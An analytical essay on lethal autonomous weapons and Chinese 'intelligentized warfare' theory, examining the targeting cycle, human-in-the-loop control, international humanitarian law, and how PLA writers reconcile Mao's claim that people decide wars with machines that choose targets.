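# Lethal autonomous weapons and the role of human command in intelligent warfare

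## Autonomous weapons and the Chinese idea of intelligentized warfare

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Armies have used mines, a crude relative of these weapons, for well over a century, and since about 1980 warships have carried guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could aim. Cheap cameras and image-recognition software have since given a similar ability to small drones, which cost so little that armies can use them by the thousand.

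The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party. Its theorists expect AI and unmanned systems, including autonomous weapons, to produce a new kind of war. They call it 智能化战争, which is translated as "intelligentized warfare" or "intelligent warfare". They also inherit Mao Zedong's claim that people decide wars more than weapons do. It is far from obvious how the two ideas fit together when a weapon picks its own target.

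### The targeting cycle

Soldiers divide an attack into a series of steps called the targeting cycle. Armies count the steps differently, but a common American version has six. Even an attack with a simple weapon can illustrate all of them. Suppose a pilot is flying a small drone with an explosive charge by watching video from its camera, and the pilot's unit is looking for an armoured vehicle behind a line of trees.

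1. **Find.** The pilot flies back and forth and watches the screen until something catches the eye. Detection software can scan the same video and draw a box around anything that resembles a vehicle.
2. **Fix.** The pilot works out where the object is and what it is: a tank, a tractor, an ambulance, one of the unit's own trucks. Software can attach a label and a score, say "armoured vehicle, 0.87". The score reflects how well the image matches the pictures that engineers used in training. By itself it tells nobody whether the crew has climbed out to surrender.
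3. **Track.** The vehicle moves, and the pilot keeps it in view. Machines have done this competently for decades.
4. **Decide.** Someone with the authority to do so settles whether to attack this object, now, with this weapon, given the orders, the law and whatever else is nearby. (The American term for this step is "target".) Software can take it over if someone has fixed the conditions beforehand: attack anything that scores above 0.8 inside this square before six o'clock.
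5. **Engage.** The pilot dives the drone into the vehicle. Guidance software can fly the last few hundred metres alone.
6. **Assess.** The unit looks, usually through a second drone, at what the explosion destroyed and who else it hit, and chooses whether to strike again. Software can compare the images from before and after.

A machine can replace a person at every step of an attack, though not equally well. Finding, tracking and steering have right answers, so engineers can test how often the software gets them right. The decision to attack also requires judging what the orders mean and what the attack is worth. To delegate that decision, people must make the judgment in advance, by writing a rule or by training a model and accepting its outputs, and then let sensor readings trigger the attack. A weapon is autonomous in the sense used here if it attacks this way, without a person choosing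 the particular target. A drone that finds, tracks and dives at a truck by itself is not autonomous in this sense if its pilot chose the truck.

### Decision support, loitering munitions and the loop

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or plans and leaves the order to attack to a person. It does much of the finding and fixing of targets, often for a whole front. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) gives the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta as examples. The three researchers, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assembled more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found requests for software to support tactical decisions such as targeting, but none for major weapon systems. Most of the requests they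 examined had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments rather than equipment for the whole force.

Formally, decision support differs from an autonomous weapon only in that a person must give the order to attack. If that person approves a list of targets without looking at it, the two differ little in effect. Recent wars provide some evidence of how often this happens.

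A loitering munition is a flying weapon that circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into the target. The term does not specify whether a person or the weapon picks the target. Operators steer many loitering munitions by video until impact, but Israel's Harpy, a design from around 1990, homes in on enemy radar emissions without an operator confirming the particular radar.

People who argue about these weapons usually ask where the human stands relative to "the loop". A person *in the loop* must approve each attack before the weapon can carry it out. A person *on the loop* watches a weapon that attacks by itself, and can veto its attacks. When people are *out of the loop*, they have no part after activating the weapon.

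A drone that locks on to a target keeps its pilot in the loop, because the pilot chooses the target. The pilot puts the crosshairs on a truck and presses a button, and the software then follows that truck and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails. But if the link has failed, the pilot cannot call off the attack when a school bus pulls up alongside. A software change alone can let the same drone search for a truck on its own after losing contact, which takes the pilot out of the loop.

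The Phalanx gun on American warships is an example of the middle position. In automatic mode, its radar searches for fast incoming objects, its computer works out which ones threaten the ship, and the gun fires unless the crew stops it. A subsonic anti-ship missile travels roughly 300 metres a second, so a ship that first detects one six kilometres away has about 20 seconds before impact. The crew can veto the shot in that time, but the main judgment comes earlier, when an officer checks that no friendly aircraft are nearby and switches on the automatic mode.

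A mine leaves people out of the loop. Whoever lays it makes one choice, possibly years before it explodes. It is debatable whether a mine should count as an autonomous weapon system, since a pressure plate only responds to weight and can't identify what is on it. States were still disputing the definition of such systems in Geneva in 2026.

### Why armies want machines to choose

Speed is the reason military writers give most readily. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on AI and future war from 2020 to 2022, whose writers generally expect AI to bring faster decisions and more precise targeting. If both sides' machines react in fractions of a second, a side that waits for human approval loses the exchange. This argument is strongest for missile defence and much weaker for an attack on a parked truck, where a half-minute delay seldom matters.

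Radio jamming is a more mundane and perhaps more pressing reason for autonomy. A pilot needs a two-way radio link with the drone, and an enemy can jam that link with fairly cheap equipment. A drone that can recognize its target on its own doesn't need the link for the last part of its flight, or for any of it. Bresnick lists maintaining communications in a high-intensity war among the obstacles that worry Chinese specialists.

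Using drones in large numbers is another reason to make them more autonomous. If every drone needs a pilot, the number of pilots limits the number of drones in the air. One of the PLA requests in the Georgetown collection asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The description leaves open whether the aircraft would be armed, but no small team could closely supervise each of 80 aircraft.

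Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, compared Chinese and Russian military writing on AI and found that Chinese authors make an economic argument for uncrewed machines. Such machines need no pressurized cockpit, and an army can copy software instead of training each new pilot. Chinese authors add that machines withstand radiation and extreme acceleration and do not feel fear, tiredness or anger. They expect people to move gradually to the rear and command the machines that do the fighting.

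Despite this enthusiasm, many of the authors Bresnick read distrust the AI they write about. They worry that unreliable systems will fight badly, fire on their own side, kill civilians or start an unintended war.

### From mechanized to intelligentized warfare

Chinese theorists see autonomous weapons as part of a historical sequence. Their central concept, the "form of warfare" (战争形态), has an official standing that Western talk of military revolutions lacks. As Puranen and Kukkola explain, the Party and PLA leadership define the current form, and their definition informs the guidelines the PLA uses to plan its forces. The idea is Marxist in origin and holds that war changes as the material conditions of society change, so an army must adapt or lose. The usual list runs from cold weapons (blades) through hot weapons (firearms) to mechanized and then informatized warfare, with intelligentized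 warfare as the next form.

The last three names also label the stages of China's military modernization. Mechanization means bringing in modern machinery and equipment. Informatization means connecting it through networks, information systems and data. Intelligentization means applying AI and related technologies to all of it. An artillery battery is a rough example. A mechanized battery has self-propelled guns and fires at a point on a map. An informatized battery receives coordinates from a drone over a network and fires a guided shell. An intelligentized battery relies on software that sifts reports from many sensors and proposes the target, or it is replaced by a swarm of drones that look for targets themselves. The PLA has been working on all three stages at once.

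Armies also seek a different kind of superiority in each form of warfare. Mechanized armies sought superior firepower and manoeuvre, while informatized armies sought superior information, meaning a clearer picture of the battlefield than the enemy has. According to Puranen and Kukkola, the winner of an intelligentized war must also act on that picture faster than the enemy, with better algorithms and data, while disrupting the thinking of the people in the enemy's system.

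PLA authors disagree about whether intelligentized warfare is a new kind of war. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida's study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes three positions. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University define intelligentized warfare as war that rests primarily on AI technologies and methods, and compare its arrival to that of gunpowder and steam. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of an army infantry college, call it the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, thinks it starts as a form of informatized warfare and could become a new kind of war, depending on how far AI develops. The disagreement matters in practice because existing habits of command can survive largely intact if AI only improves the information that reaches a commander, but if AI takes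 over part of the decision-making, someone has to specify which part.

Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, whom Puranen and Kukkola cite, expect an early phase of intelligentized warfare, with AI doing routine work such as intelligence analysis, to peak by 2030. Around 2050, autonomous drones and small swarms would fight with their commanders increasingly out of the loop. At some unspecified later date, general AI would take charge of whole formations. The official sources give no date for the full arrival of intelligentized war, and a 2021 forecast about the pace of AI deserves little trust.

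### The official milestones

The leadership took up the idea quickly. According to Iida, the 2015 defence white paper still referred only to informatization. In October 2017 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, told the 19th Party congress that mechanization would be basically achieved by 2020 and the modernization of the armed forces basically complete by 2035 (China Daily, 2017). He also promised, in China Daily's words, to "speed up development of intelligent military".

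Two years later, the State Council Information Office published the next white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019). War was evolving towards its informatized form, the government wrote, "and intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In the same passage, it admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanizing, urgently needed to improve its informatization, and lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. Intelligentization, the third stage, was thus official policy before mechanization, the first, was complete. The white paper also set the aim of a world-class force by the middle of the century.

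In his report to the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, Xi called on the armed forces to study the characteristics and laws of informatized and intelligent warfare and to develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster. He returned to the subject most recently on 30 July 2026, when he spoke to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, ahead of the PLA's anniversary. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he asked for wider military use of unmanned intelligent technologies to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". As the word "gradually" implies, the goal was still unmet nine years after the first call.

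All this sets a direction but gives commanders no rules on when a machine may fire. As of late 2026, the PLA appears to have published no full official doctrine of intelligentized warfare. Bresnick wrote in June 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for such a war and had deliberately kept the definitions vague. At the end of 2025, Puranen and Kukkola reported that China, unlike Russia, had not yet published any strategic document on the military uses of AI. They also noted that China's strategic guidelines still name informatized warfare as the prevailing form of war.

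*PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* (Tang, 2026) shows that the PLA's Regulations on Military Theory Work, in force since 1 March 2026, are not the missing text. They govern how the PLA produces theory: who proposes research, who supervises it and who tests the results. They require researchers to study how to win informatized and intelligentized wars, which implies that the leadership still considers the question open. The PLA has not released even these regulations in full, and Tang suggests that observers watch for changes in doctrine in the coming years.

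On 24 November 2026, the Chinese army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, was still printing essays on the basics of intelligentized warfare. In one, *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (张 and 孟, 2026) describe how AI changes the way commanders understand a battle. They propose that the human brain judge quality and the machine calculate quantity.

*Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) argues instead that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, already codifies the idea as doctrine. The textbook is good evidence of what the university teaches its officers, but it does not bind a commander as an order does, and later evidence suggests that the theory is still being developed. The PLA may have issued secret instructions, but outsiders have to work from speeches, textbooks and articles. Bresnick does not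 claim that the people who write such articles have influence inside the PLA, and warns that censorship may shape what they publish.

### The legal rules and the forum in Geneva

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to all weapons. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel the attack if it proves unlawful.

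Image recognition may help with distinction, at least when military targets are easy to recognize by sight. Proportionality is harder to automate because the military advantage of destroying a given vehicle depends on the battle around it and can disappear within an hour. The duty to call off an attack is hard to meet when a weapon has lost contact with its operator.

States meet in Geneva to discuss whether these rules are enough. They do so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one state's objection can hold up a text.

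The law places duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. Chinese military theory also gives people the decisive role, though its reasons have more to do with winning than with law. Both took shape when a person, even if hurried or badly informed, normally aimed the weapon. Weapons that pick their own targets raise the question of what people must still decide if they are to remain decisive in war.

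## The thesis that people and weapons win wars in combination

Mao Zedong gave the thesis its classic wording in 1938 in *On Protracted War*, a series of lectures collected in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*. Japan had launched a full-scale invasion of China the year before, with far better arms, and many Chinese expected to lose. Mao disputed their reasoning, which was that China needed military and economic power equal to Japan's to draw level and greater power to win, and could get neither.

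Mao rejected the theory that "weapons decide everything". He held that weapons are an important factor in war but that "it is people, not things, that are decisive", because military and economic power "is necessarily wielded by people". He argued that Japan's power, which a small minority wielded through coercion, could not count as superiority for long if most Chinese, most Japanese and most of the rest of the world opposed Japan's war.

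Mao estimated that Japan would need some fifty divisions, about 1.5 million men, and up to two years to take its next objectives. It would then run short of troops, and a long stalemate would follow in which guerrillas wore the occupiers down. China would counter-attack once its own strength, Japan's difficulties and foreign support had all grown enough. Weapons matter throughout this forecast, and Mao delayed the counter-offensive partly because China would not have the equipment for it sooner.

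In Mao's 1938 passage, "people" thus means whole populations, who decide the war over several years. The passage is not about who aims a particular gun, since Mao could assume that a person did.

### From people's war to a formula for fighting power

Mao's doctrine of people's war turned the claim into a method of mobilizing the population, letting the enemy overextend itself, and wearing it down. He wrote in 1934 that "the revolutionary war is a war of the masses," in a passage that opens the chapter on people's war in *Quotations from Mao Tse Tung*. His defence minister, Lin Biao, restated the doctrine in 1965 in *Long Live the Victory of People's War!*, which the Party's newspaper printed that year and again in 1967. The doctrine hardly changed while Mao lived, and it gave the army a reason to put off modernizing.

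Mao took weapons seriously in practice. In a study of his arms policy, Zeng Min and Li Quanlin (2022) recount how the threat of war and nuclear blackmail after 1949 convinced him that advanced weapons were extremely important. Under him, China went from assembling and copying foreign arms to designing its own. It tested its first atomic bomb less than a year before Lin's tract appeared.

Later theorists moved further towards technology. In *The Chinese Way of War*, Thomas (2020) reviewed the titles in the journal *China Military Science* from 1999 to 2003 and found 21 articles on high-tech war and one on people's war. One of the 21 had the English title "Science and Technology: The First Decisive Factor in High-Tech Local Wars". A count of titles in one journal is weak evidence of what officers believed, but a PLA author could evidently give technology the place that Mao had reserved for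 people.

The slogan remained in use through all this. Xia Chengxiao and Zhang Hongmei repeated in *PLA Daily* (2023) that people, not things, are the main factor in who wins a war. On the same page, three other writers forecast that AI "staff officers" would replace large human staffs, and that combat units would pick up tasks from a network much as couriers accept delivery orders, under rules meant to keep everything within the commander's intent. Mao's sentence also appears in Taiwan, where Hsieh Tai-hsi (謝台喜) repeats it almost word for word in an essay for officers on the defence ministry's website.

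Chinese military teaching commonly expands the slogan into a formula in which fighting power (战斗力) consists of people, weapons, and the way the two are combined (人、武器装备、人与武器的结合方式), though the wording varies. The last element covers organization, training, tactics and command, and is not listed in Mao's 1938 passage.

An essay on discipline in *PLA Daily* (2020) illustrates why it matters how people and weapons are combined. It cites Napoleon's remark that two Mamelukes, horsemen of Egypt, would beat three French soldiers, while 1,000 French soldiers would always beat 1,500 Mamelukes. Both fights involve the same kinds of men and weapons, but in the larger one French discipline outweighs the Mamelukes' better riding and swordplay. The essay lists numbers, weapons and discipline as the things that make an army strong. This list is close to the textbook formula but narrower, since discipline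 is only one part of how an army combines people with weapons.

"People-weapons integration" is one English rendering of 人与武器的结合, but the translation is not settled, and "the combination of man and weapons" would do as well. 结合 is an everyday Chinese word for joining things together. The phrase applies equally to a squad that has learned to use its rifles and to the electronics or implants that "integration" may suggest.

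Chinese theorists also call technology decisive, but in determining the form of warfare. A 2019 *PLA Daily* article on the design of war treats a leap in equipment as the "fundamental, decisive" mark of a new form of warfare, and derives changes in organization and tactics from it. This is consistent with the belief that people decide who wins. But if organization and tactics follow from the equipment, people decide less than the slogan suggests.

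### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the thesis can be laid out like this:

1. People make weapons, choose among them and direct them.
2. A weapon has an effect only when people use it.
3. Fighting power therefore depends on how well people and weapons fit together.
4. So people remain decisive, however capable the weapon.

Suppose a brigade commander releases 40 drones over a square of countryside, with instructions to attack self-propelled guns until dusk. Each drone searches, recognizes a gun and dives into it without further contact with the commander. In one village inside the square, an old self-propelled gun stands on a plinth as a war memorial.

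People made these drones, and the commander chose to send them. It is less clear whether anyone *directs* them, because the commander specifies only an area and a category of object, not a particular gun. With a rifle, choosing the target and directing the weapon are practically one act, so Mao had no reason to separate them. PLA authors expect weapons for which these are separate acts. One writer in *PLA Daily* (April 2021) predicts that machines trained on data will identify targets, plan their actions and strike by themselves.

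It is also true that the drones do nothing until somebody launches them. But "use" covers much less here than it does with a rifle. A rifleman is still looking at the target, more or less, when the bullet leaves the barrel. The commander's part ends at launch, perhaps an hour before the first explosion, and the result depends on facts that the commander may not have had, such as the memorial in the village. (Some weapons also have an effect when nobody fires them. A nuclear missile deters from its silo, though only because people expect that somebody might launch it.)

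The claim about fit between people and weapons holds up best. A pilot's steady hand no longer matters, but other kinds of fit matter more than before. The pictures used in training must resemble the enemy's guns under camouflage or snow, the category "self-propelled gun" must match what the commander wants destroyed, and the staff must know when not to use the drones. A *PLA Daily* article on precision strikes (March 2021) proposes that machines gather and analyse the intelligence, and that the result be combined with human thinking and experience to pick out the enemy's key targets. This requires a person to take part when the target is chosen, so if a weapon chooses alone, people must make their contribution beforehand.

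The enemy will also attack the fit between people and weapons. The April 2021 writer recalls that before the Normandy landings, the Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area for every one they sent to Normandy, and dropped two tons of bombs there for every ton on Normandy, so that the Germans would expect the landing near Calais. The writer says people will also deceive machines this way in future. Human judgment doesn't reliably protect against deception, as the Germans' mistake shows, but a staff can grow suspicious halfway through an operation and change its mind, while the 40 drones can adjust only as far as somebody has prepared them to.

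The conclusion does not follow from any of this. If fighting power depends on the fit between two things, neither of them is decisive just for that reason. A toy equation shows why. Let fighting power be

F = P × W × C,

where P is the quality of the people, W the quality of the weapons and C how well the army combines them. Doubling P has exactly the same effect as doubling W. Now take two armies that combine people and weapons equally well. If army A has people twice as good and army B has weapons five times as good, B is ahead by 2.5 to 1. If the advantages are the other way round, with A's people five times as good and B's weapons only twice as good, A is ahead by the same margin. Which factor "decides" depends on how far the two sides differ in each, and that can change from war to war.

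Fighting power surely doesn't reduce to three numbers, but using the equation requires deciding whether engineers' skill belongs under weapons (W) or people (P), which the slogan leaves unclear. If it goes under W, people seem to matter less with every generation of weapons. If it goes under P, people will always come out decisive, because every good weapon then counts as a human achievement, and no war could count against the thesis.

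### Four readings of the thesis

People who repeat that people decide wars may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The *historical* reading is about what has won wars so far. Mao's forecast was partly right. China held out until 1945, and the war lasted as long as he had predicted. But American sea and air power, two atomic bombs and the Soviet invasion of Manchuria did much of what he had expected China's counter-offensive to do, though he had allowed for foreign help. Hsieh's essay in Taiwan, which repeats the slogan, also reports a consensus among military commentators that high technology won the 1991 Gulf War. The record supports the modest claim that better weapons often fail to bring victory and that determined people can outlast a better-armed enemy. This evidence comes from wars in which people chose nearly all the targets, so it is a poor guide to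 wars in which they do not.

On the *explanatory* reading, machine intelligence is human intelligence that people stored in advance. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), two scholars of international relations in Beijing, give this some support by describing current AI as essentially a tool that processes data according to explicit rules. An essay in *PLA Daily* (May 2021) goes further and predicts that the contest of algorithms will be the ultimate duel of *human* intelligence. Yet the same essay calls decisions based only on a commander's experience dull and slow, so the human intelligence it refers to is apparently that of the people who build the models.

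This claim is largely right about where machine intelligence comes from. People collect the data, design the training and decide when the result is good enough. "Explicit rules" is a less accurate description of the result. Engineers specify how a neural network learns, but nobody writes down which patterns of pixels count as a gun, and engineers can't read those patterns off the finished network. "Stored" is also a little misleading, because training can yield more than anyone put in. Go programs have been playing strong moves that surprised their own designers since 2016. People also can't store judgments about situations they didn't foresee, so if no engineer thought of war memorials, the drone contains no human judgment about whether to attack one.

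The *normative* reading is that people ought to decide. This claim needs an argument from ethics, law or prudence, which neither of the readings above provides. Suppose the brigade belongs to an army that owes its victories to popular support, and that its country's best engineers wrote the recognition software. The drones destroy the enemy's artillery, but they also destroy the memorial and kill the family sitting beside it. The historical and explanatory readings are both true in this story, since people won the war and human intelligence went into every part of the weapon. Yet everyone ignored the normative reading, because nobody judged whether to attack the object in the village or thought that anyone should.

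A plan for intelligent joint operations in *PLA Daily* (February 2020) contrasts informatized war, which has "people in the loop", with intelligentized war, which has "data in the loop". Autonomous systems would take over work such as cleaning data and recognizing patterns, and people would assist them. The plan covers sensing, not permission to fire. But someone who believed only that people have won past wars and that people built the sensors could extend it to firing without contradicting either belief.

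An essay on the risks of military AI in *PLA Daily* (May 2020) warns that human supervision could weaken greatly, or even disappear, from tactics up to strategy. With less time to react, each side would have more reason to strike first, and an automated misjudgment at the strategic level could be catastrophic. The essay describes a prisoner's dilemma in which these risks are unlikely to stop anyone, because no great power dares to fall behind. The risks are good prudential reasons for keeping people in charge, but they concern accidents and escalation, and one could accept them without believing that people decide wars.

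On the *political* reading, the thesis is about who controls the army. Mao said in a November 1938 speech that "the Party commands the gun", a principle that still shapes the army. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, finds that the need for a military loyal to the Party dominates China's defence policy. In Xi Jinping's goal for the armed forces, as worded in the official exposition *建设一支听党指挥能打胜仗作风优良的人民军队*, obedience to the Party comes first and the ability to win second.

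Autonomous weapons could look attractive or alarming from this point of view. A drone cannot defect, join a coup or refuse an order out of conscience, but if it sinks the wrong ship, it may start a crisis that nobody in Beijing chose. The Party therefore has its own reason to insist on control. That reason is strongest where one attack could have political consequences and much weaker where the target is one truck among hundreds. The Party could be satisfied with strict control over who may activate the weapons and where, which may not include control over each individual attack.

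### Who are "the people"?

Jia Yushu (2020), who studies the philosophy of technology at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, complains in *现代化战争中的人和装备* that nobody has said which people are supposed to be decisive. He allows that the thesis may hold as abstract philosophy, but writes that those who apply it to real armies risk looking ridiculous. He considers three groups who might be the decisive people.

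Jia considers three groups that could be the "people" who decide wars. Those who *operate* the equipment were decisive in the age of swords, he says, when everything depended on what a fighter could do with the blade. Mechanization made that claim hard to maintain, and intelligentized war eliminates the operators first. Those who *develop* the equipment put ever more knowledge into it, but they do not fight, and Jia denies that they settle the outcome. Those who *own* it can raise armies and start wars, but both sides have owners and only one side wins, so he concludes that the result depends on the equipment each side owns. On this argument, none of the three groups is the decisive factor.

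Jia does not think that this belittles human beings, because he argues that equipment is human reason in material form. His example is Guan Yu, a general of the late Han dynasty who in legend wields an enormous bladed polearm. If everyone has the same weapon, Guan Yu wins, but even he would give up his blade for a machine gun. When people and weapons both vary, weapons vary more, because inventions accumulate and personal skill does not. The machine gun beats the master because it is the work of what Jia calls an "invisible creative group", everyone whose knowledge went into making it. He writes that modern equipment is itself the soldier, and that human soldiers will move from fighting wars to designing them.

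Jia's argument about owners would also rule out equipment as a deciding factor, since both sides have equipment and only one wins. A factor that both sides possess can still decide a war if one side has an advantage in quantity or quality, and this is as true of generals, engineers and governments as it is of tanks. Jia's list also omits two important groups, commanders, who direct the equipment without operating, developing or owning it, and the nation as a whole, which is what Mao was talking about.

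Even so, Jia's question is fair, and the best reply draws on his own claim that an invisible group stands behind every weapon. If so, "people" can mean more than one group, and one can ask who made each decision. In the case of the 40 drones, engineers chose the training pictures, procurement officers accepted an error rate, the commander drew the square and set the hour, and political leaders ordered the war. The operator has dropped out, as Jia says, but the thesis never depended on operators alone, and people still make the decisions at every stage.

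Zhang and Ma (2025), a professor and a librarian at the PLA's National Defense University, support the thesis. In *People's war principle drives PLA development*, they count civilian expertise in data and communications among the decisive advantages of modern war. This extends Mao's idea of "the people" to include programmers, which is reasonable if the question is how a country wins.

However, this reply spreads the decision over hundreds of people, most of them far from the battle and some of them years removed from it, and none of them decided to attack the memorial. That is acceptable when explaining a victory, but it makes the reply much less useful to an investigator who wants to know who should answer for what happened to the family in the village, because "people" is then as vague a term as Jia found it.

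### American maxims and human-machine teaming

American military sayings and doctrine also stress the importance of people, but the examples here don't involve mobilizing the masses or obeying a party. The special operations forces teach that "humans are more important than hardware", which mostly means selecting and training good people before buying them equipment. Major Daniel David's *Who Decides* (2007) quotes General Patton's line that wars "may be fought with weapons but they are won by men". A summary of US Army doctrine by The Lightning Press, a publisher of military handbooks, lists five "dynamics" of combat power and calls leadership the most essential.

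David's argument is also more fragile than Mao's. He says that a robot has no intuition, cannot sense that something is wrong and cannot act without orders. Each improvement in the machines weakens this argument, and there have been many since 2007. Mao's reason, that people wield the power, would hold however intelligent the weapon became, as long as people still wielded it.

The two traditions come closest on human-machine teaming, which divides a task between people and AI so that each does the part it does better. Hoffman (2025) reviews *Human, Machine, War*, an American anthology whose editors expect victory to go to the side that best develops the "dynamic product" of human factors and new technology, which is nearly the Chinese formula. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, in a survey of 52 articles, finds that Chinese writers describe intelligent warfare as a combination of human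 and machine intelligence, and Iida reports that they expect joint decisions by officers and AI to become normal. John Shanahan, a contributor to the American anthology who used to run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns that nobody has much idea of the hazards of combining many such teams.

Peter Layton argues in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025) that a team of people and machines thinks jointly, and that the machine can gain more influence than the people without anyone intending it. AI handles quantities well, so a team that relies on it may come to favour fighting whose results can be counted. Attrition produces figures for destroyed vehicles and dead soldiers, while the panic and collapse that manoeuvre aims to cause in the enemy's command are harder to quantify. Layton suggests that decision-support software may have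 contributed to Ukraine's turn to positional warfare in 2023, but admits that this cannot be proved. Minefields and massed artillery seem a likelier cause.

Layton's general point does not depend on Ukraine. An army can combine people with machines and still let the machines' analysis outweigh human judgment. He wants designers to set the balance between the two deliberately. Even a well-chosen balance will hold only if commanders with a screen full of numbers still consider what those numbers don't measure.

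## What Chinese military writers conclude about commanding machines

A commander who believes that people decide wars still has to settle whether a person must approve each strike. Chinese military writers have argued about this for most of a decade, largely in newspapers. In October 2021, Kevin Pollpeter and Amanda Kerrigan of CNA, an American research organization, surveyed the early years of the debate. They searched Chinese media for "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare" and collected 52 articles. Their search covered the period from 18 October 2017, the day Xi Jinping called for faster military intelligentization at the Party congress, to 1 December 2020.

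PLA Daily supplied 69 per cent of the articles. The rest came from five other outlets with ties to the Party, the government or the army. Writers at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest research institute, produced more than a quarter of the total.

Of the 52 articles Pollpeter and Kerrigan sorted by theme, 34 discussed human-machine teaming and 11 raised ethical questions. Most of the writers on teaming expected people to remain the dominant partner, while a minority expected machines to replace them in time. Pollpeter and Kerrigan don't say how many held each view. They also warn that these are press articles, not research, and that the writers' opinions may not match the technology the PLA is building.

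Their search terms probably missed some relevant articles too. They found no discussion of how first strikes by autonomous systems might escalate a war, although PLA Daily had published an essay on roughly that danger in May 2020.

### Three arguments for human command

Several writers in the CNA sample, including Shi Xiaogang and He Lei, point out that people will still have to invent, design, produce and manage intelligent weapons. This has no bearing on who approves an attack, because an engineer can design a weapon to attack with or without human permission.

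Li Dapeng and Ma Rongsheng argue that war is a conflict between people, and that an army wins by changing what a human enemy thinks and wants. This is a good reason for people to set the aims of a war and to judge when the other side is ready to stop. It also applies to the occasional tactical decision, such as whether to spare a bridge that the enemy might use to retreat. It has much less bearing on whether a person should confirm the identity of a target, such as a truck.

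Others hold that machines lack human ingenuity and flexibility. Li Xu made this case in an October 2019 article, "Intelligent Warfare Will Not Let People Walk Away". Li writes that war is an art as well as a science, and that machines cannot imitate the flexible tactics the PLA has used to beat stronger armies. Li adds that every weapon has a fatal weakness, and that people are better than machines at finding the one in an enemy's AI.

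Of the three arguments, only Li Xu's depends on what machines can't do, so it could stop holding as machines improve. It also supports human planning much more than human approval of attacks, because approving one strike after another mostly takes attention rather than the ingenuity needed to devise a feint.

All three arguments are compatible with letting weapons choose their targets, and most of the writers seem more or less to accept both. Pollpeter and Kerrigan conclude that the majority want people in command, especially at the strategic level, with only limited human control over machines in tactical fighting.

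### The argument from speed

The minority argue that future war will be too fast and too complicated for people. Many of them rely on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat by the American pilot John Boyd in which the side that completes it faster gains the advantage. Chai Shan expects AI command systems to run the loop so quickly that they replace people in it. Dong Jianmin keeps people in the chain of command but doubts that the human brain can still process the information it receives. Some writers in the sample expect decision times to fall from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds.

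According to a May 2021 essay in PLA Daily, the loop took about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, drones over Nagorno-Karabakh were finding and striking targets almost at once.

Humans still made the decisions in the last of these cases, although the falling figures might suggest that their role was ending. The Turkish-made drones that did much of the damage in Nagorno-Karabakh had crews on the ground who watched the video and released the missiles. The drones could strike quickly because each carried both the camera and the missiles, so nobody had to pass the target to another unit.

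Extra speed also stops being useful beyond a certain point. The anti-ship missile described earlier flies at 300 metres a second, so it covers only 30 centimetres in a millisecond. A ship that decides in a nanosecond rather than a millisecond gains no practical advantage. The speed argument is sound when the few seconds a person needs to decide would take up most of the time available, as in missile defence, but the writers tend to extend it to all of war.

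Li Minghai, whom The Washington Times (2019) places at the PLA's National Defense University, makes a different argument for machine command, based on the quality of its decisions. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and Li concludes from this that the strategic ability of neural networks will take people "out of the loop". Other writers in the CNA sample reply that a Go player sees the whole board, while a commander works from incomplete and contradictory reports. That is a fair objection to the analogy, though human commanders face the same problem.

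### A scale from human orders to machine command

The writers' positions fall roughly on a scale. The table gives one article for each, as CNA describes it.

| What people do | What machines do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Make the decisions in person, at every level of command | Inform commanders, and fight on their orders | Li Xu, October 2019 |
| Deploy forces, set targets and missions, define success | Search, strike and assess the damage | Dong Wei and Gao Kai, June 2019 |
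| Supply goals, software and data | Carry out the mission | Fu Wanjuan, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei, January 2020 |
| Support the machines' decisions | Grasp the situation and decide | Li Minghai, January 2019 |

Li Xu wants commanders at all levels to make decisions personally, determine when operations begin and issue the combat orders, and calls total autonomy for machines a disaster for the human race. Yet Li also allows that autonomous systems may one day need no human control once people have decided when and how to use them. The brigade commander with 40 drones could satisfy most of this by signing the order to launch, without anyone looking at the old gun on its plinth in the village.

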